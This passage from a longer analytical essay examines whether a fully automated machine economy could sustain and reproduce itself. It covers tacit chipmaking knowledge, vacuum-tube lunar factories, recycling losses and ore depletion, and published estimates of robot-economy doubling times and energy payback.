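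The interviewer, Clara Collier, says it is hard to separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy, since somebody has to mine the ores and organise the transport. There may also be little profit in automating the production of an obscure component far up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation together. If they don't, a single unautomated supplier could stop the fabs once stocks of its product ran out.

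### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Making chips requires knowing how to run the machines as well as having them. Lee tells Cotra it is quite possible that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a certain machine needs to avoid a certain problem. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that skilled workers have it but it is not written down.

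Cotra gives two replies. First, AI companies will already have trained their systems on this knowledge, because automating those workers' jobs is profitable. Second, future AI systems may be intelligent enough to recover it. They would study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply depends on how strong the incentive is. Lee doubts that automation would make a fab run much faster. If it didn't, the main saving would be a few thousand salaries. Cotra answers that AI companies want many more chips than TSMC can supply, so the profit would come from building more fabs. Lee agrees that new fabs would be profitable but suspects that the hard part is moving Taiwanese expertise to other countries.

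If Lee is right about that, he has strengthened Cotra's case, because capturing the expertise would be worth a lot of money. It still wouldn't be easy. Workers would have to demonstrate what they know while sensors recorded it, and some faults are so rare that they might not appear for years. The fabs also buy from thousands of firms that have their own know-how and much less money to spend on automation.

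The second reply is harder to assess. An AI that learned much more from each experiment than human engineers would need fewer experiments. But a wafer still takes months to pass through an advanced fab, and a mistake in an early step may not show until the chip is finished. Engineers shorten the wait by testing a few steps at a time and running many tests in parallel, and an AI could do the same. Greater intelligence would speed up the recovery, but there is no good estimate of how much.

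Lee and Cotra are also considering different situations. Lee's thought experiment removes the experts overnight and leaves everyone else to start from nothing. Cotra expects machines to take over the work gradually, while the experts are still there to correct them, and Lee accepts that by then an AI might have the information that the people in his thought experiment would need. His "decades" is therefore a reasonable warning about suddenly losing the experts, but we can't infer from it how long automation would take. He also says he doesn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to have a strong view.

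### Cruder electronics

A machine economy could avoid much of this chain by giving up modern chips. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes a lunar factory that grows from a 10-tonne seed and copies itself every six months. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, keeps each technology as simple as possible so that the factory can make it from common local minerals.

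For example, he proposes powering the factory with a reactor based on Magnox, an early British design that converts 25 to 30 per cent of its heat into electricity. A later design converts 40 per cent, but it runs hotter and needs more exotic alloys. The factory would have to find and extract the extra metals for those alloys, and then reproduce all the equipment for doing so.

The same principle applies to every other part. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology* (Ellery, 2017) lists lunar substitutes for the materials engineers use on Earth. Nickel or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt replaces copper wire, electromagnets with silicon steel cores replace rare-earth magnets, silicone replaces most plastics, and vacuum tubes replace chips.

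A vacuum tube is a switch or amplifier in which a hot electrode gives off electrons, another electrode collects them, and a grid between the two controls the flow. In *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources*, Ellery (2022) explains that making one takes only tungsten, nickel, glass, alloy wiring and a coating of metal oxides. The Moon can supply all of these, partly from metallic meteorites. He considers chips impossible to make there because the usual chemicals are scarce, the process needs extreme temperatures and tightly controlled conditions, and a chip plant costs too much. Chips also work poorly under lunar radiation and temperature swings. Several of these obstacles are specific to the Moon and would be weaker for a machine economy on Earth, which would have the chemicals and might inherit the plants.

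Using tubes means losing an enormous amount of computing power. The ENIAC computer of the 1940s had almost 17,500 of them, weighed over 25 tonnes and used 150 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilograms and 9 watts per tube. Ellery gives about 2,200 logic gates for the 8051, a modest processor for controlling equipment. Even with only one tube per gate, an 8051 built like ENIAC would weigh about 3 tonnes and use 19 kilowatts. On the same assumptions, a modern computer, which Ellery puts at about 500 million gates, would weigh roughly 700,000 tonnes and use more than 4 gigawatts, the entire power supply of over 2,000 of his factories.

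Ellery agrees that a conventional computer made of tubes is impractical, and proposes analogue neural networks instead. Each artificial neuron is a small circuit that multiplies incoming voltages by adjustable weights and adds the results. A digital processor needs many gates for the same arithmetic. Analogue circuits also tolerate imprecise components, so they suit a factory with crude manufacturing methods.

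He argues that such networks grow much more slowly than ordinary processors as the task gets harder, but the theorem he cites doesn't support that. It shows that a neural network can do the work of a logic circuit in fewer successive layers, but its limit on the network's size is slightly larger than the circuit. He also points out that some neural networks can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can, but this doesn't establish how long they would take.

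The demonstrations so far are very small. Ellery's group has steered a desktop rover around obstacles with a two-neuron circuit and simulated a trainable network with three neurons in its middle layer. Neither is close to what directing a mine and a smelter would require.

Progress in making the parts has also been slow. In 2017 Ellery expected a working prototype of a printer that could copy its own motors and electronics within about six years. By the time of *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), his group had printed a prototype electric motor that still needed some assembly by hand, and had deposited molten aluminium on silicone plastic, but had not yet printed a vacuum tube. In *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (2025), Ellery reported turning simulated lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. This is a step from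 raw material to usable feedstock, but only for one metal in a laboratory.

Vacuum tubes therefore make matter closure easier and information closure harder. They might control motors and furnaces, but they could not run today's AI systems, which need vast numbers of advanced chips. Ellery answers that a simple self-replicating factory could later build more complicated machines, since a universal constructor can in principle build anything. But the factory would then have to develop the precision and purity that chipmaking requires, and so would need most of the supply chain that the tubes were meant to avoid.

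On Earth, older kinds of silicon chip look like a better compromise than vacuum tubes. The processors of around 1980 had features large enough to print with ordinary ultraviolet light and took far fewer steps to make than modern chips, yet they were far smaller and more efficient than tubes. Machines could use chips like these for routine control and save the advanced ones for the AI. If they inherited the world's data centres, they would start with a large stock of advanced chips and have until those wore out to learn how to make more.

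## Materials: recycling, losses and fresh ore

A worn-out machine still contains almost all the atoms that went into it, so a machine economy might be able to turn its scrap into new machines indefinitely, without mining fresh ore. The laws of physics allow this, although the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in the 1970s that they forbid it. In practice, recycling loses so much material that no industry has come close to doing it.

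### The fourth law of thermodynamics

Georgescu-Roegen drew his reasons from everyday observations. Parts rub together and crack, pipes clog, metal fatigues, and the material ends up "scattered to the four corners of the world". He proposed a "fourth law of thermodynamics" to cover this. Mayumi, his former student, states it in two forms: all matter in a closed system must eventually become unavailable, and complete recycling in such a system is impossible. In physics, a closed system exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings. The Earth is very nearly closed, since it gains little matter from meteorites and loses little as escaping gas.

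The law was meant to counter what Georgescu-Roegen's side called the "energetic dogma", the belief that people can recycle almost anything if they have enough energy. Mayumi names the chemist Glenn Seaborg as a believer.

Bianciardi, Tiezzi and Ulgiati (1993), in *Complete recycling of matter*, objected that the fourth law contradicts known physics. The second law of thermodynamics prevents entropy from falling only in an isolated system. A closed system is not isolated, because it can take in high-quality energy and give off heat, which carries entropy away. The matter inside can then return to its original state as often as the energy supply allows. For example, sunlight separates fresh water from salt every day by evaporating seawater.

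Mayumi sympathises with Georgescu-Roegen's concerns but accepts the objection. His counterexample is the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that repeatedly cycles the same gas, with none entering or leaving. He describes the whole Earth as such an engine, running between the hot Sun and cold space. The example leaves out the wear that worried Georgescu-Roegen, because a Carnot engine has no friction. But wear only moves atoms around, and the only physical limit on putting them back is the energy required.

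Georgescu-Roegen called the degradation of materials "material entropy" and admitted that he had no formula for it. Mayumi concludes that it is not entropy in the physicist's sense. A broken string of pearls, one of Georgescu-Roegen's favourite examples, has gained no entropy that a physicist would count. How degraded a heap of scrap is depends on its contents, the available technology, what people want to make from it, and how plentiful energy and minerals are.

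Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, also found that the second law does not prevent total recycling. However, the system needs an outside source of exergy (the part of energy that can do useful work) and a large stockpile of inactive material.

Suppose that a population of machines loses 0.25 per cent of its metal to dumps each year, and that other machines can recover only a thousandth of the dumps' contents in a year. The dumps grow until the amount recovered each year equals the amount lost. They are then a stockpile holding two and a half times as much metal as the machines do, and the system needs no more fresh ore. Recycling can therefore be slow and still be complete, as long as all the lost metal ends up somewhere the machines can work, including the sea if metal washes out there.

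Some writers still defend the fourth law on theoretical grounds. Romeiro and Sá Earp (2012), in *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth*, argue that every round of recycling must lose some matter, because production would otherwise be a perpetual motion machine. *Thermodynamic Roots of Economics*, from CASSE, which campaigns for an economy without growth, also argues that the second law rules out perfect recycling. Neither argument works for an economy that runs on sunlight, because it constantly uses up exergy and so is not a perpetual motion machine, however often it reuses the same atoms.

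Lozada (2016), in *The Hotelling Rule for Entropy-Constrained Economic Growth*, looks for a limit to which this objection would not apply. He treats the Earth and Sun as one system and asks whether economic activity could hasten its heat death, the state in which nothing more can happen. In theory it could, but he concludes that this limit probably does not constrain the economy in practice.

Baş (2026), in *The Role of Energy and Entropy in Economic Thought*, finds that criticism of the fourth law usually depends on the difference between impossibility in practice and impossibility in principle. Bianciardi and colleagues drew the same distinction in the title of a 1996 reply. The critics are right on the question of principle, but Georgescu-Roegen has a much stronger case in practice because of the resources recycling requires.

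Mayumi tries to model the energy and equipment that recycling requires. His model has five processes, which supply energy, make equipment and spare parts, make consumer goods, recycle all the waste, and keep the population alive. As waste increases, recycling takes more energy and equipment and leaves less for people. He judges the conditions for complete recycling too demanding to meet. A machine economy with no people to supply could put more of its output into recycling.

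Its recycling equipment would also wear out, though, and add to the waste. If recycling a tonne of material wears out m tonnes of equipment, and recycling that equipment wears out more, the total to recycle is

total material to recycle = original waste ÷ (1 − m)

This has the same form as the formula for the parts list of a self-copying factory. At m = 0.1 the extra work is only 11 per cent, so wear in the recycling plant does not by itself make recycling impractical. If m reaches 1, the plant loses as much material to wear as it recovers, which could happen with very dilute material even if energy were free.

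### The work of separation

When one mole of an ideal gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) spreads into N times its original volume, its entropy rises by R ln N, and squeezing it back takes at least RT ln N of work. Here R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. The same reasoning gives the least work needed to extract a substance that makes up a small fraction x of the particles in an ideal mixture:

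minimum work per mole = −RT ln x

Average rock in the Earth's crust contains very roughly one copper atom in 50,000. At room temperature, the minimum work needed to separate out the copper is about 27 kilojoules per mole, or 0.12 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, enough to run a two-kilowatt kettle for three and a half minutes.

A real plant would need thousands of times as much energy. A kilogram of copper at this concentration is spread through about 17 tonnes of rock, and fine grinding typically takes around 15 kilowatt-hours a tonne, so grinding alone would use about 250 kilowatt-hours. It would also wear perhaps half a kilogram of steel off the mill for each tonne of rock, so the plant would lose about 8 kilograms of steel as powder for each kilogram of copper. Grinding still wouldn't release the copper, because in ordinary rock copper atoms mostly sit inside the crystals of other minerals,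 which the plant would have to dissolve or melt.

The gap is so large because the minimum depends on the logarithm of the concentration, while a plant has to handle all the rock. If the copper were ten times as dilute, the minimum would rise by only about a fifth, but there would be ten times as much rock to dig and grind. Georgescu-Roegen noticed part of this when he wrote that physicists can describe an ideal device for unmixing gases, but nobody has thought of a reliable counterpart for liquids or solids. Mayumi adds that every mixture needs its own procedure, often with many steps.

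Mining companies avoid most of the work of concentrating metal by choosing deposits where geological processes have already done much of it. Ore containing about 0.5 per cent copper is some 80 times richer than average rock. Its copper is in separate mineral grains, so processing plants can grind the ore and float these grains off on bubbles. Some later steps happen by themselves. Lozada mentions that when smelters melt ore, the metal-rich layer, called matte, separates spontaneously from the slag. This separation increases entropy and also makes the material more useful.

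Scrap can be harder to separate than ore. When a shredded car goes into a steel furnace, copper from its wires and motors dissolves in the molten steel. Steelmakers remove many other impurities by oxidising them, but iron oxidises more readily than copper, so the copper stays. Even a few tenths of a per cent of copper can make steel crack during hot rolling. Steelmakers usually dilute the scrap with iron made from ore or use it for products that tolerate more copper, such as reinforcing bars. High recycling rates for steel therefore depend partly on a continuing supply of ore.

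### The arithmetic of losses

If a fraction r of a material survives each cycle of use and recycling, rⁿ of the original amount is left after n cycles. Half is gone after ln 0.5 ÷ ln r cycles.

| Recovered per cycle | Cycles until half is gone | Cycles until 99 per cent is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 | 6.6 |
| 80 per cent | 3.1 | 21 |
| 95 per cent | 13.5 | 90 |
| 99 per cent | 69 | 458 |

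How quickly recycling losses add up depends on how long the products last. If each round of recycling recovers 95 per cent of the material, machines that last 20 years would lose half their original material in about 270 years, while computers that last five years would do so in under 70.

A system that stays the same size has to replace these losses. If its stock of material is S and its products last L years on average, S/L wears out each year, and the fresh material it needs is

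fresh input per year = S(1 − r) ÷ L

A 100-tonne factory with machinery that lasts 20 years and 95 per cent recovery needs only a quarter of a tonne of new material a year. A fleet of robots could probably dig that up easily, so a system of constant size would gain little from recycling the last few per cent.

Growth changes the result completely. If the stock grows at a rate g, it needs a further gS each year, and no improvement in recycling can supply it, because scrap can only replace what has worn out. At 3 per cent growth, the same factory needs 3.25 tonnes of fresh material a year, of which 3 tonnes are for growth. If a constant fraction of the stock wears out each year, the largest share of new products that can come from scrap is

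recycled share = r ÷ (1 + gL)

Recycling can supply 59 per cent of the material needed by the factory growing at 3 per cent a year. For a population of factories that doubles every year, with the same 20-year machinery, it can supply less than 7 per cent, even if recycling is perfect. A system can close its material loop only when it stops growing, so a self-reproducing machine economy would depend mainly on mining while it expanded.

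### What people recover today

The broadest measure of present recycling is the Circularity Metric, which Circle Economy's *The Circularity Gap Report 2025* defines as the share of secondary materials in total material consumption. Deloitte, which worked on the report, gives the share as 6.9 per cent, down from 7.2 per cent in the previous edition. Total material consumption is 106 billion tonnes a year, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Global circularity rate fell to 6.9%*, and the secondary share has fallen by 2.2 percentage points since 2015.

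Sitra's *Circularity Gap Report 2025* (2026) attributes the fall to rising extraction, growing stocks and persistent waste, which have outpaced recycling, so the fall does not mean people are recycling less. The figure is a poor guide to what a machine economy could achieve, because the total includes food, fuel and building materials. Nobody can recycle coal after burning it, and gravel in a new road will not be available again for decades.

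Figures for individual metals are more useful. The United Nations International Resource Panel's *Recycling Rates of Metals* (2011) estimated how much of the metal in discarded products is recycled. *Losses and lifetimes of metals in the economy* (Charpentier Poncelet et al., 2022) estimated how long metals stay in use before they are lost, including all rounds of recycling. In a steady system, this time is roughly L ÷ (1 − r), where L is the average number of years a metal spends in each use and r is the fraction recycled after each use. Dividing 100 by this time gives the percentage of the stock that fresh ore has to replace each year.

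| Metal | Recycled when discarded | Average time before loss | Stock to replace each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 70–90 per cent | 150 years | 0.7 per cent |
| Copper | about half | 50 years | 2 per cent |
| Minor metals of electronics, such as gallium and indium | under 1 per cent | 12 years | 8 per cent |

The times are averages for whole groups (ferrous, non-ferrous and speciality metals), so the one for copper is only approximate.

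Some of this is dissipative loss, in which use or processing scatters the material too thinly for anyone to recover it. Brake pads shed copper onto roads, ships' antifouling paint releases it into the sea, and rain slowly washes zinc off galvanised roofs. But Charpentier Poncelet and colleagues found that for 43 of the 61 metals they studied, the largest losses happen in waste management and recycling, when metal reaches a scrapyard or dump and nobody recovers it.

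Machines could probably do much better at that stage. People throw electronics into mixed rubbish because sorting it costs more than the metal is worth, whereas robots that built their own equipment could record what was in each part and design the equipment to be taken apart. Electronics would be the hardest to recycle. A circuit board contains dozens of elements, many in milligram amounts, in layers that can't be unscrewed. Smelters recover the copper, gold and palladium, but tantalum and the rare earths go into the slag. A smelter designed to recover those would tend to lose other elements.

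The supply of minor metals also depends on the mining of other metals. Gallium comes mostly from processing aluminium ore, and indium and germanium largely from zinc ore. A machine economy that recycled all its zinc and closed its zinc mines would lose its main source of fresh indium, so it might have to fully recycle several metals at once or keep mining zinc it didn't need.

### The technosphere's waste

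The geologist Peter Haff uses the word "technosphere" for the worldwide system of technology, including the people in it. In *Technology as a geological phenomenon* (2014), he ranks it with the atmosphere and the biosphere because of its global extent, its consumption of energy and matter, and what he regards as its autonomy. But the technosphere has no way yet to recycle its own waste, and Haff considers its status provisional until it does.

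Haff compares this with the Great Oxidation Event, which began about 2.4 billion years ago. Photosynthetic microbes released oxygen as waste, and as it built up in the air, it was poisonous to much of existing life. Other organisms later came to depend on oxygen, which now circulates between plants and animals. Ayres (1989) makes a similar comparison in *Industrial Metabolism*. He writes that the biosphere is now a very nearly perfect recycling system but was not one when life began, and that industry today resembles that early stage.

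The comparison supports Haff's view that waste can transform the system that produces it, but it gives little reason to expect a quick end. Life carried on for hundreds of millions of years with its oxygen cycle far from complete. It still does not recycle all its materials by itself. Some phosphorus always washes into the sea and settles in sediments, and weathering rock supplies more, so living things have in effect relied on fresh ore for their whole history.

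### How long ore could stand in

Copper is a good test case because it is useful in almost every machine and fairly scarce. About 450 million tonnes are in use. The US Geological Survey has estimated that known deposits contain about 2.1 billion tonnes more and undiscovered ones another 3.5 billion. If a machine economy took over the present stock, kept it constant and lost 2 per cent a year, it would need 9 million tonnes of fresh copper annually, less than half of what people mine now. At that rate, the known and undiscovered deposits together would last about 600 years. If its machines lasted 20 years and it recovered 95 per cent of their copper when they wore out, the deposits would last about 5,000 years.

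If the economy grows, the deposits run out much sooner and better recycling hardly helps. At 3 per cent growth a year, they would last about 70 years with today's losses and 84 with the better recycling. If the economy doubled every year, they would be gone in less than four years.

The machines might keep running after the copper ore ran out, because aluminium also conducts electricity. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the crust, and iron about 5 per cent. Ayres (2005) points out in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* that twelve elements, including iron, aluminium, magnesium, manganese and silicon, account for 99.23 per cent of the continental crust's mass. A machine economy that used these elements for nearly everything, as the designers of the lunar factory tried to do, could save its scarce metals for the few jobs where nothing else works.

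Ayres himself is less optimistic about substitution. He argues that people could not make a barren planet habitable within 200 years using only sunlight, water and average rock. Most of his reasons concern human needs, such as breathable air, a varied diet and a mild climate. Machines do not need these, and would corrode more slowly without oxygen.

Ayres's remaining worry was carbon, because he could see no plausible substitute for oil, gas and coal as raw materials for plastics and other complex chemicals. He also doubted that any practical process besides photosynthesis could make hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide. This now looks too pessimistic, since commercial plants already combine carbon dioxide with hydrogen to make methanol, which chemical companies can turn into plastics. The process takes a lot of energy, but Ayres estimates that the whole economy uses little more than 0.01 per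 cent of the exergy that arrives from the Sun.

A machine economy of roughly today's size could replace the material it loses with fresh ore for centuries, or for thousands of years with good recycling. A fast-growing one would use up the rich deposits of scarcer metals within decades or even years. It would then have to slow down, redesign its machines around common elements, or use far more energy to extract metals from poorer rock.

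## Energy and the speed of reproduction

How long the ore lasted would depend mostly on how fast a machine economy grew, which would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. The most detailed estimate is in Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that American industry could double about once a year with its present methods if robots and AI did all the work. Energy supply limits that rate more than any other industry does.

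### Producing more than wears out

A population of machines lasts only if it makes new machines at least as fast as the old ones wear out. Suppose that a machine produces 0.8 of its own replacement each year, and that a tenth of the machines wear out annually. The population then grows at

g = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per year

and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.99 years. If each machine produced only 0.1 of a replacement a year, the population would stay the same size, and at 0.05 it would halve every 14 years. Survival therefore takes only an eighth of the productivity that annual doubling does.

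*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this condition as a ratio, the production rate r divided by the retirement rate d. The ratio is 8 in the example above, and a population dies out if it stays below 1. But r may change as the population grows. In the paper's model, each robot makes re^(Ka) robots a year, where a is the number of robots and K measures how much a larger population helps or hinders production. If K is positive and r is less than d, there is a critical number of robots:

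critical number = −ln(r ÷ d) ÷ K

A population below the critical number dies out, and one above it keeps growing. If r is half of d and each extra million robots raises productivity by about 10 per cent, the critical number is about 7 million. If K is negative, for instance because resources run short, a growing population levels off at a stable size.

Machines may also have to spend some of their output on other things. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use an equation in which only a share s of output goes into new machines. If p is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, growth is

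g = sp − d

When s is one half, the number of machines in the first example grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and doubles in 2.3 years. Halving reinvestment more than halves growth, because the machines still wear out at the same rate. Trammell and Korinek add that if better technology keeps raising p, growth speeds up, and the number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second.

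### From one machine to many industries

In practice, no machine copies itself alone. A steel mill needs electricity, a power station needs steel, and both need machinery. Economists track these dependencies with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For an economy that grows steadily and puts all its output back into production, the tables lead to the equation

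x = Ax + gBx

where

- x is the list of how much of each good the economy makes in a year;
- A is the table of what production uses up, and each entry gives the amount of one good that an industry needs per unit of its own output, counting both current inputs, such as electricity, and replacements for worn-out equipment;
- B is the table of the equipment and buildings that each industry must already have in order to make one unit of output a year;
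- g is the growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

Ax is therefore what the economy needs to keep going at its present size, and gBx is the extra equipment it needs to grow. For the single machine, B is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, because making one machine a year takes 1.25 machines. A tenth of those wear out each year, so A is 0.125. The equation becomes 1 = 0.125 + 1.25g, which again gives g = 0.7.

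The economy can grow only if A is productive, which means that some mix of industries makes more of every good than it uses up. If making a tonne of steel used up more than a tonne of steel, counting the steel in all the other inputs, no mix of industries would leave anything over. In mathematical terms, the largest eigenvalue of A has to be less than 1. The equation can then be rearranged as

x = g(I − A)⁻¹Bx

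where I is the identity matrix. The term (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, which adds up the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on back through the supply chain. It does the same job as 1 ÷ (1 − m) in the formulas for parts lists and recycling plants. The fastest steady growth rate is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A)⁻¹B, and the matching x is the mix of industries that achieves it.

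Binder calls this the von Neumann growth rate. Von Neumann, who also designed a self-copying machine, published a model in the 1930s of an economy in which goods produce more goods. He proved that such an economy has a maximum rate at which everything in it can expand together. His model assumed the economy could have any number of workers as long as it supplied their food and other necessities. This assumption is unrealistic for people, who take many years to grow up, but it fits robots well.

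One industry can hold back the rest. Suppose that making one machine a year requires factory equipment equivalent to half a machine, and power-station equipment equivalent to a whole machine to run the factory. The total is 1.5, so if a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the growth rate g is 1 ÷ 1.5 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57. Halving the factory equipment needed raises g to 0.7, but halving the power-station equipment needed raises it to 0.9.

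### What the American tables imply

Binder uses the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and official figures for each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. He also counts the public roads and water systems that industry depends on. He then removes the workers and adds two new industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works day and night. An eight-chip server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers.

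The second figure is much less certain because it depends on the assumption that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain. Binder acknowledges that plausible estimates of the number needed span a factor of 10,000.

He calculates the growth rate for several working patterns. In the table below, "present hours" means factories run as they do now, and "round the clock" means they never close but still stop for maintenance. Each row adds a complication to those above it.

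| | Present hours: growth per year | Doubling time | Round the clock: growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace labour | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes time to install | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
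| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If factories never stopped, the rate in the fourth row would be 0.95, a doubling time of nine months. Binder expects a robot economy's doubling time to be between nine months and 1.2 years, before accounting for consumption.

Robots and computers make little difference to growth because they are a small part of total output. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot makers account for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent. In Binder's (2026) calculations, a tenfold increase in their cost cuts the growth rate with round-the-clock operation from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the economy still doubles in a year and a half. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* says that such an increase would not affect growth significantly, which is too strong given the size of that drop.

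Delays matter more as growth gets faster. While a factory is under construction, the materials in it produce nothing, and the rest of the economy could have used them to grow. For a single type of machine that makes p copies a year, each needing T years to install, growth without wear satisfies

g = pe^(−gT)

If p is 0.8, a delay of six months reduces growth to 0.59 a year and a delay of two years reduces it to 0.38. With the six-month delay, making the machine ten times as productive raises growth only about fourfold, to 2.4 a year. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. He considers this realistic because builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and because Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

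He repeated the free-labour calculation with less detailed tables for 18 industrial countries. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are distorted. The American result is therefore not peculiar to American industry, although all these countries use broadly similar methods.

### Starting from the present economy

An economy can grow this fast only if it has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output today but 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from 5 to 20 per cent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change using 71 broader industries and keeping people's consumption at today's level.

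Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and other industries can supply what they need. Of the industries that matter most for growth, energy is the slowest to double, because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less to divert to it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output. With factories running round the clock, energy output takes 2.4 years to double, or about four years with realistic construction delays. If the economy also reinvests only half its output and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

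Scrapping shops, offices and other buildings for materials would save a few months at most. People still use most of them, and houses contain little that a factory needs.

So even if full automation arrived tomorrow, the physical economy would take several years to double. Binder's model may underestimate how fast it would grow, since investors would probably start building robot factories before automation was complete. But the model also assumes that the robots are good at construction from the first day, which may lead it to overestimate growth.

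### Energy payback

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to generate as much energy as it took to make and install. A solar panel that takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours to make and install and generates 1,000 a year has a payback time of one year. If it lasts 25 years, it generates 25 times that energy, so an economy powered by such panels could maintain itself.

Growing quickly is harder. If T is the payback time and f is the share of all energy that goes into making more energy equipment, the energy supply can grow no faster than

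g = f ÷ T

With an energy payback time of one year, the energy supply would take at least eight months to double, even if all of it went to making more panels. If two-thirds went to mines, robots and other factories instead, doubling would take at least 2.1 years. Wear and installation delays would lengthen both times.

The same idea applies to every industry, since steel mills contain steel and machine tools make machine tools. In the equation for an economy with many industries, each entry on the diagonal of (I − A)⁻¹B is one industry's payback time, including its indirect use of its own product. The economy cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the longest of these times.

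Binder estimates that power generation in an American economy running on solar electricity has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The payback time for machine-tool makers is only about a month. The economy as a whole could grow at 0.48 a year, so power generation accounts for most of the limit. With fossil fuels, energy still has the longest payback times, but they are only 30 to 40 days. That version of the economy, which leaves out the offices and services that only human workers need, grows at 1.15 a year. Free energy would raise this only to about 1.5, so energy is one constraint among several.

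A growing machine economy could not rely on fossil fuels for long. Binder estimates that a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. He calculates that switching entirely to electricity, at the equipment prices he expects in 2030, would reduce the round-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 per year to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and batteries. These rates correspond to doubling times of 1.4 and 1.5 years, before accounting for construction delays. At today's costs, he expects a doubling time closer to two years than one. The solar growth rate is an overestimate, because it assumes only four hours of battery storage for factories that run all night.

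Lighter equipment could greatly shorten the energy payback time. People build solar panels to survive decades outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help make its successors. Binder has worked out a design for plastic-film panels that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last one year, with iron-air batteries for the night. He estimates a payback time of about ten days, including power lines 1,000 kilometres long. After allowing for factories and delays, he finds this energy system could double in about 16 days.

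This calculation is about equipment that nobody has built. The batteries, for example, need a catalyst that has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests, which is much less than a year of use. The calculation also covers only energy, but an economy that doubled every 16 days would have to produce chip factories at the same rate, and those have much longer supply chains than plastic film.

### Robots that pay for themselves

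Other estimates start from how quickly a robot earns back its price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a $100,000 humanoid robot would do so in less than six months. Binder estimates six weeks for a $30,000 robot that works nonstop and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour.

These payback times are measured in money and are a poor guide to how fast robots could reproduce. The robot's earnings depend on human wages, which would probably fall for any work that robots did more cheaply. Its price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory's owners spread that cost over many years of production. If robots doubled every few months, they would need new factories almost as fast as new robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than their own earnings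 would allow. That is true at first, but investors could buy machine tools only as fast as manufacturers made them.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar start with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Adding the cost of new factories, and of building them quickly, raises their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to a year or less, because AI would take over the office and engineering work that makes up part of a robot's price.

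Davidson and Hadshar's other method compares the output of American manufacturing in 2022, about $2.6 trillion, with its $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the factories would take about two years to produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital. Davidson and Hadshar think that expert management by AI could make this two to four times faster, so they again arrive at about a year. They give this as the first doubling time in their main text, though they end the appendix by suggesting "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

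Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, and both estimates rely on US government figures for the same industries. But Binder's calculation improves on theirs by following the supply chain back to the mines and power stations.

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be much faster. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a certain number of times, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. Any number of doublings would then fit within six years. Nothing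 physical can double infinitely often in that time, so this acceleration has to stop at some point.

Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines could double their numbers, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. But a rat eats ready-made proteins and fats, which makes it more like a factory that receives finished components than one that starts from ore. Algae grow from water, air, minerals and sunlight, and some double within hours, but they don't have to make steel or computer chips. These examples show that rapid reproduction is physically possible, but not that an industrial economy could achieve it.

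### Weak points in the estimates

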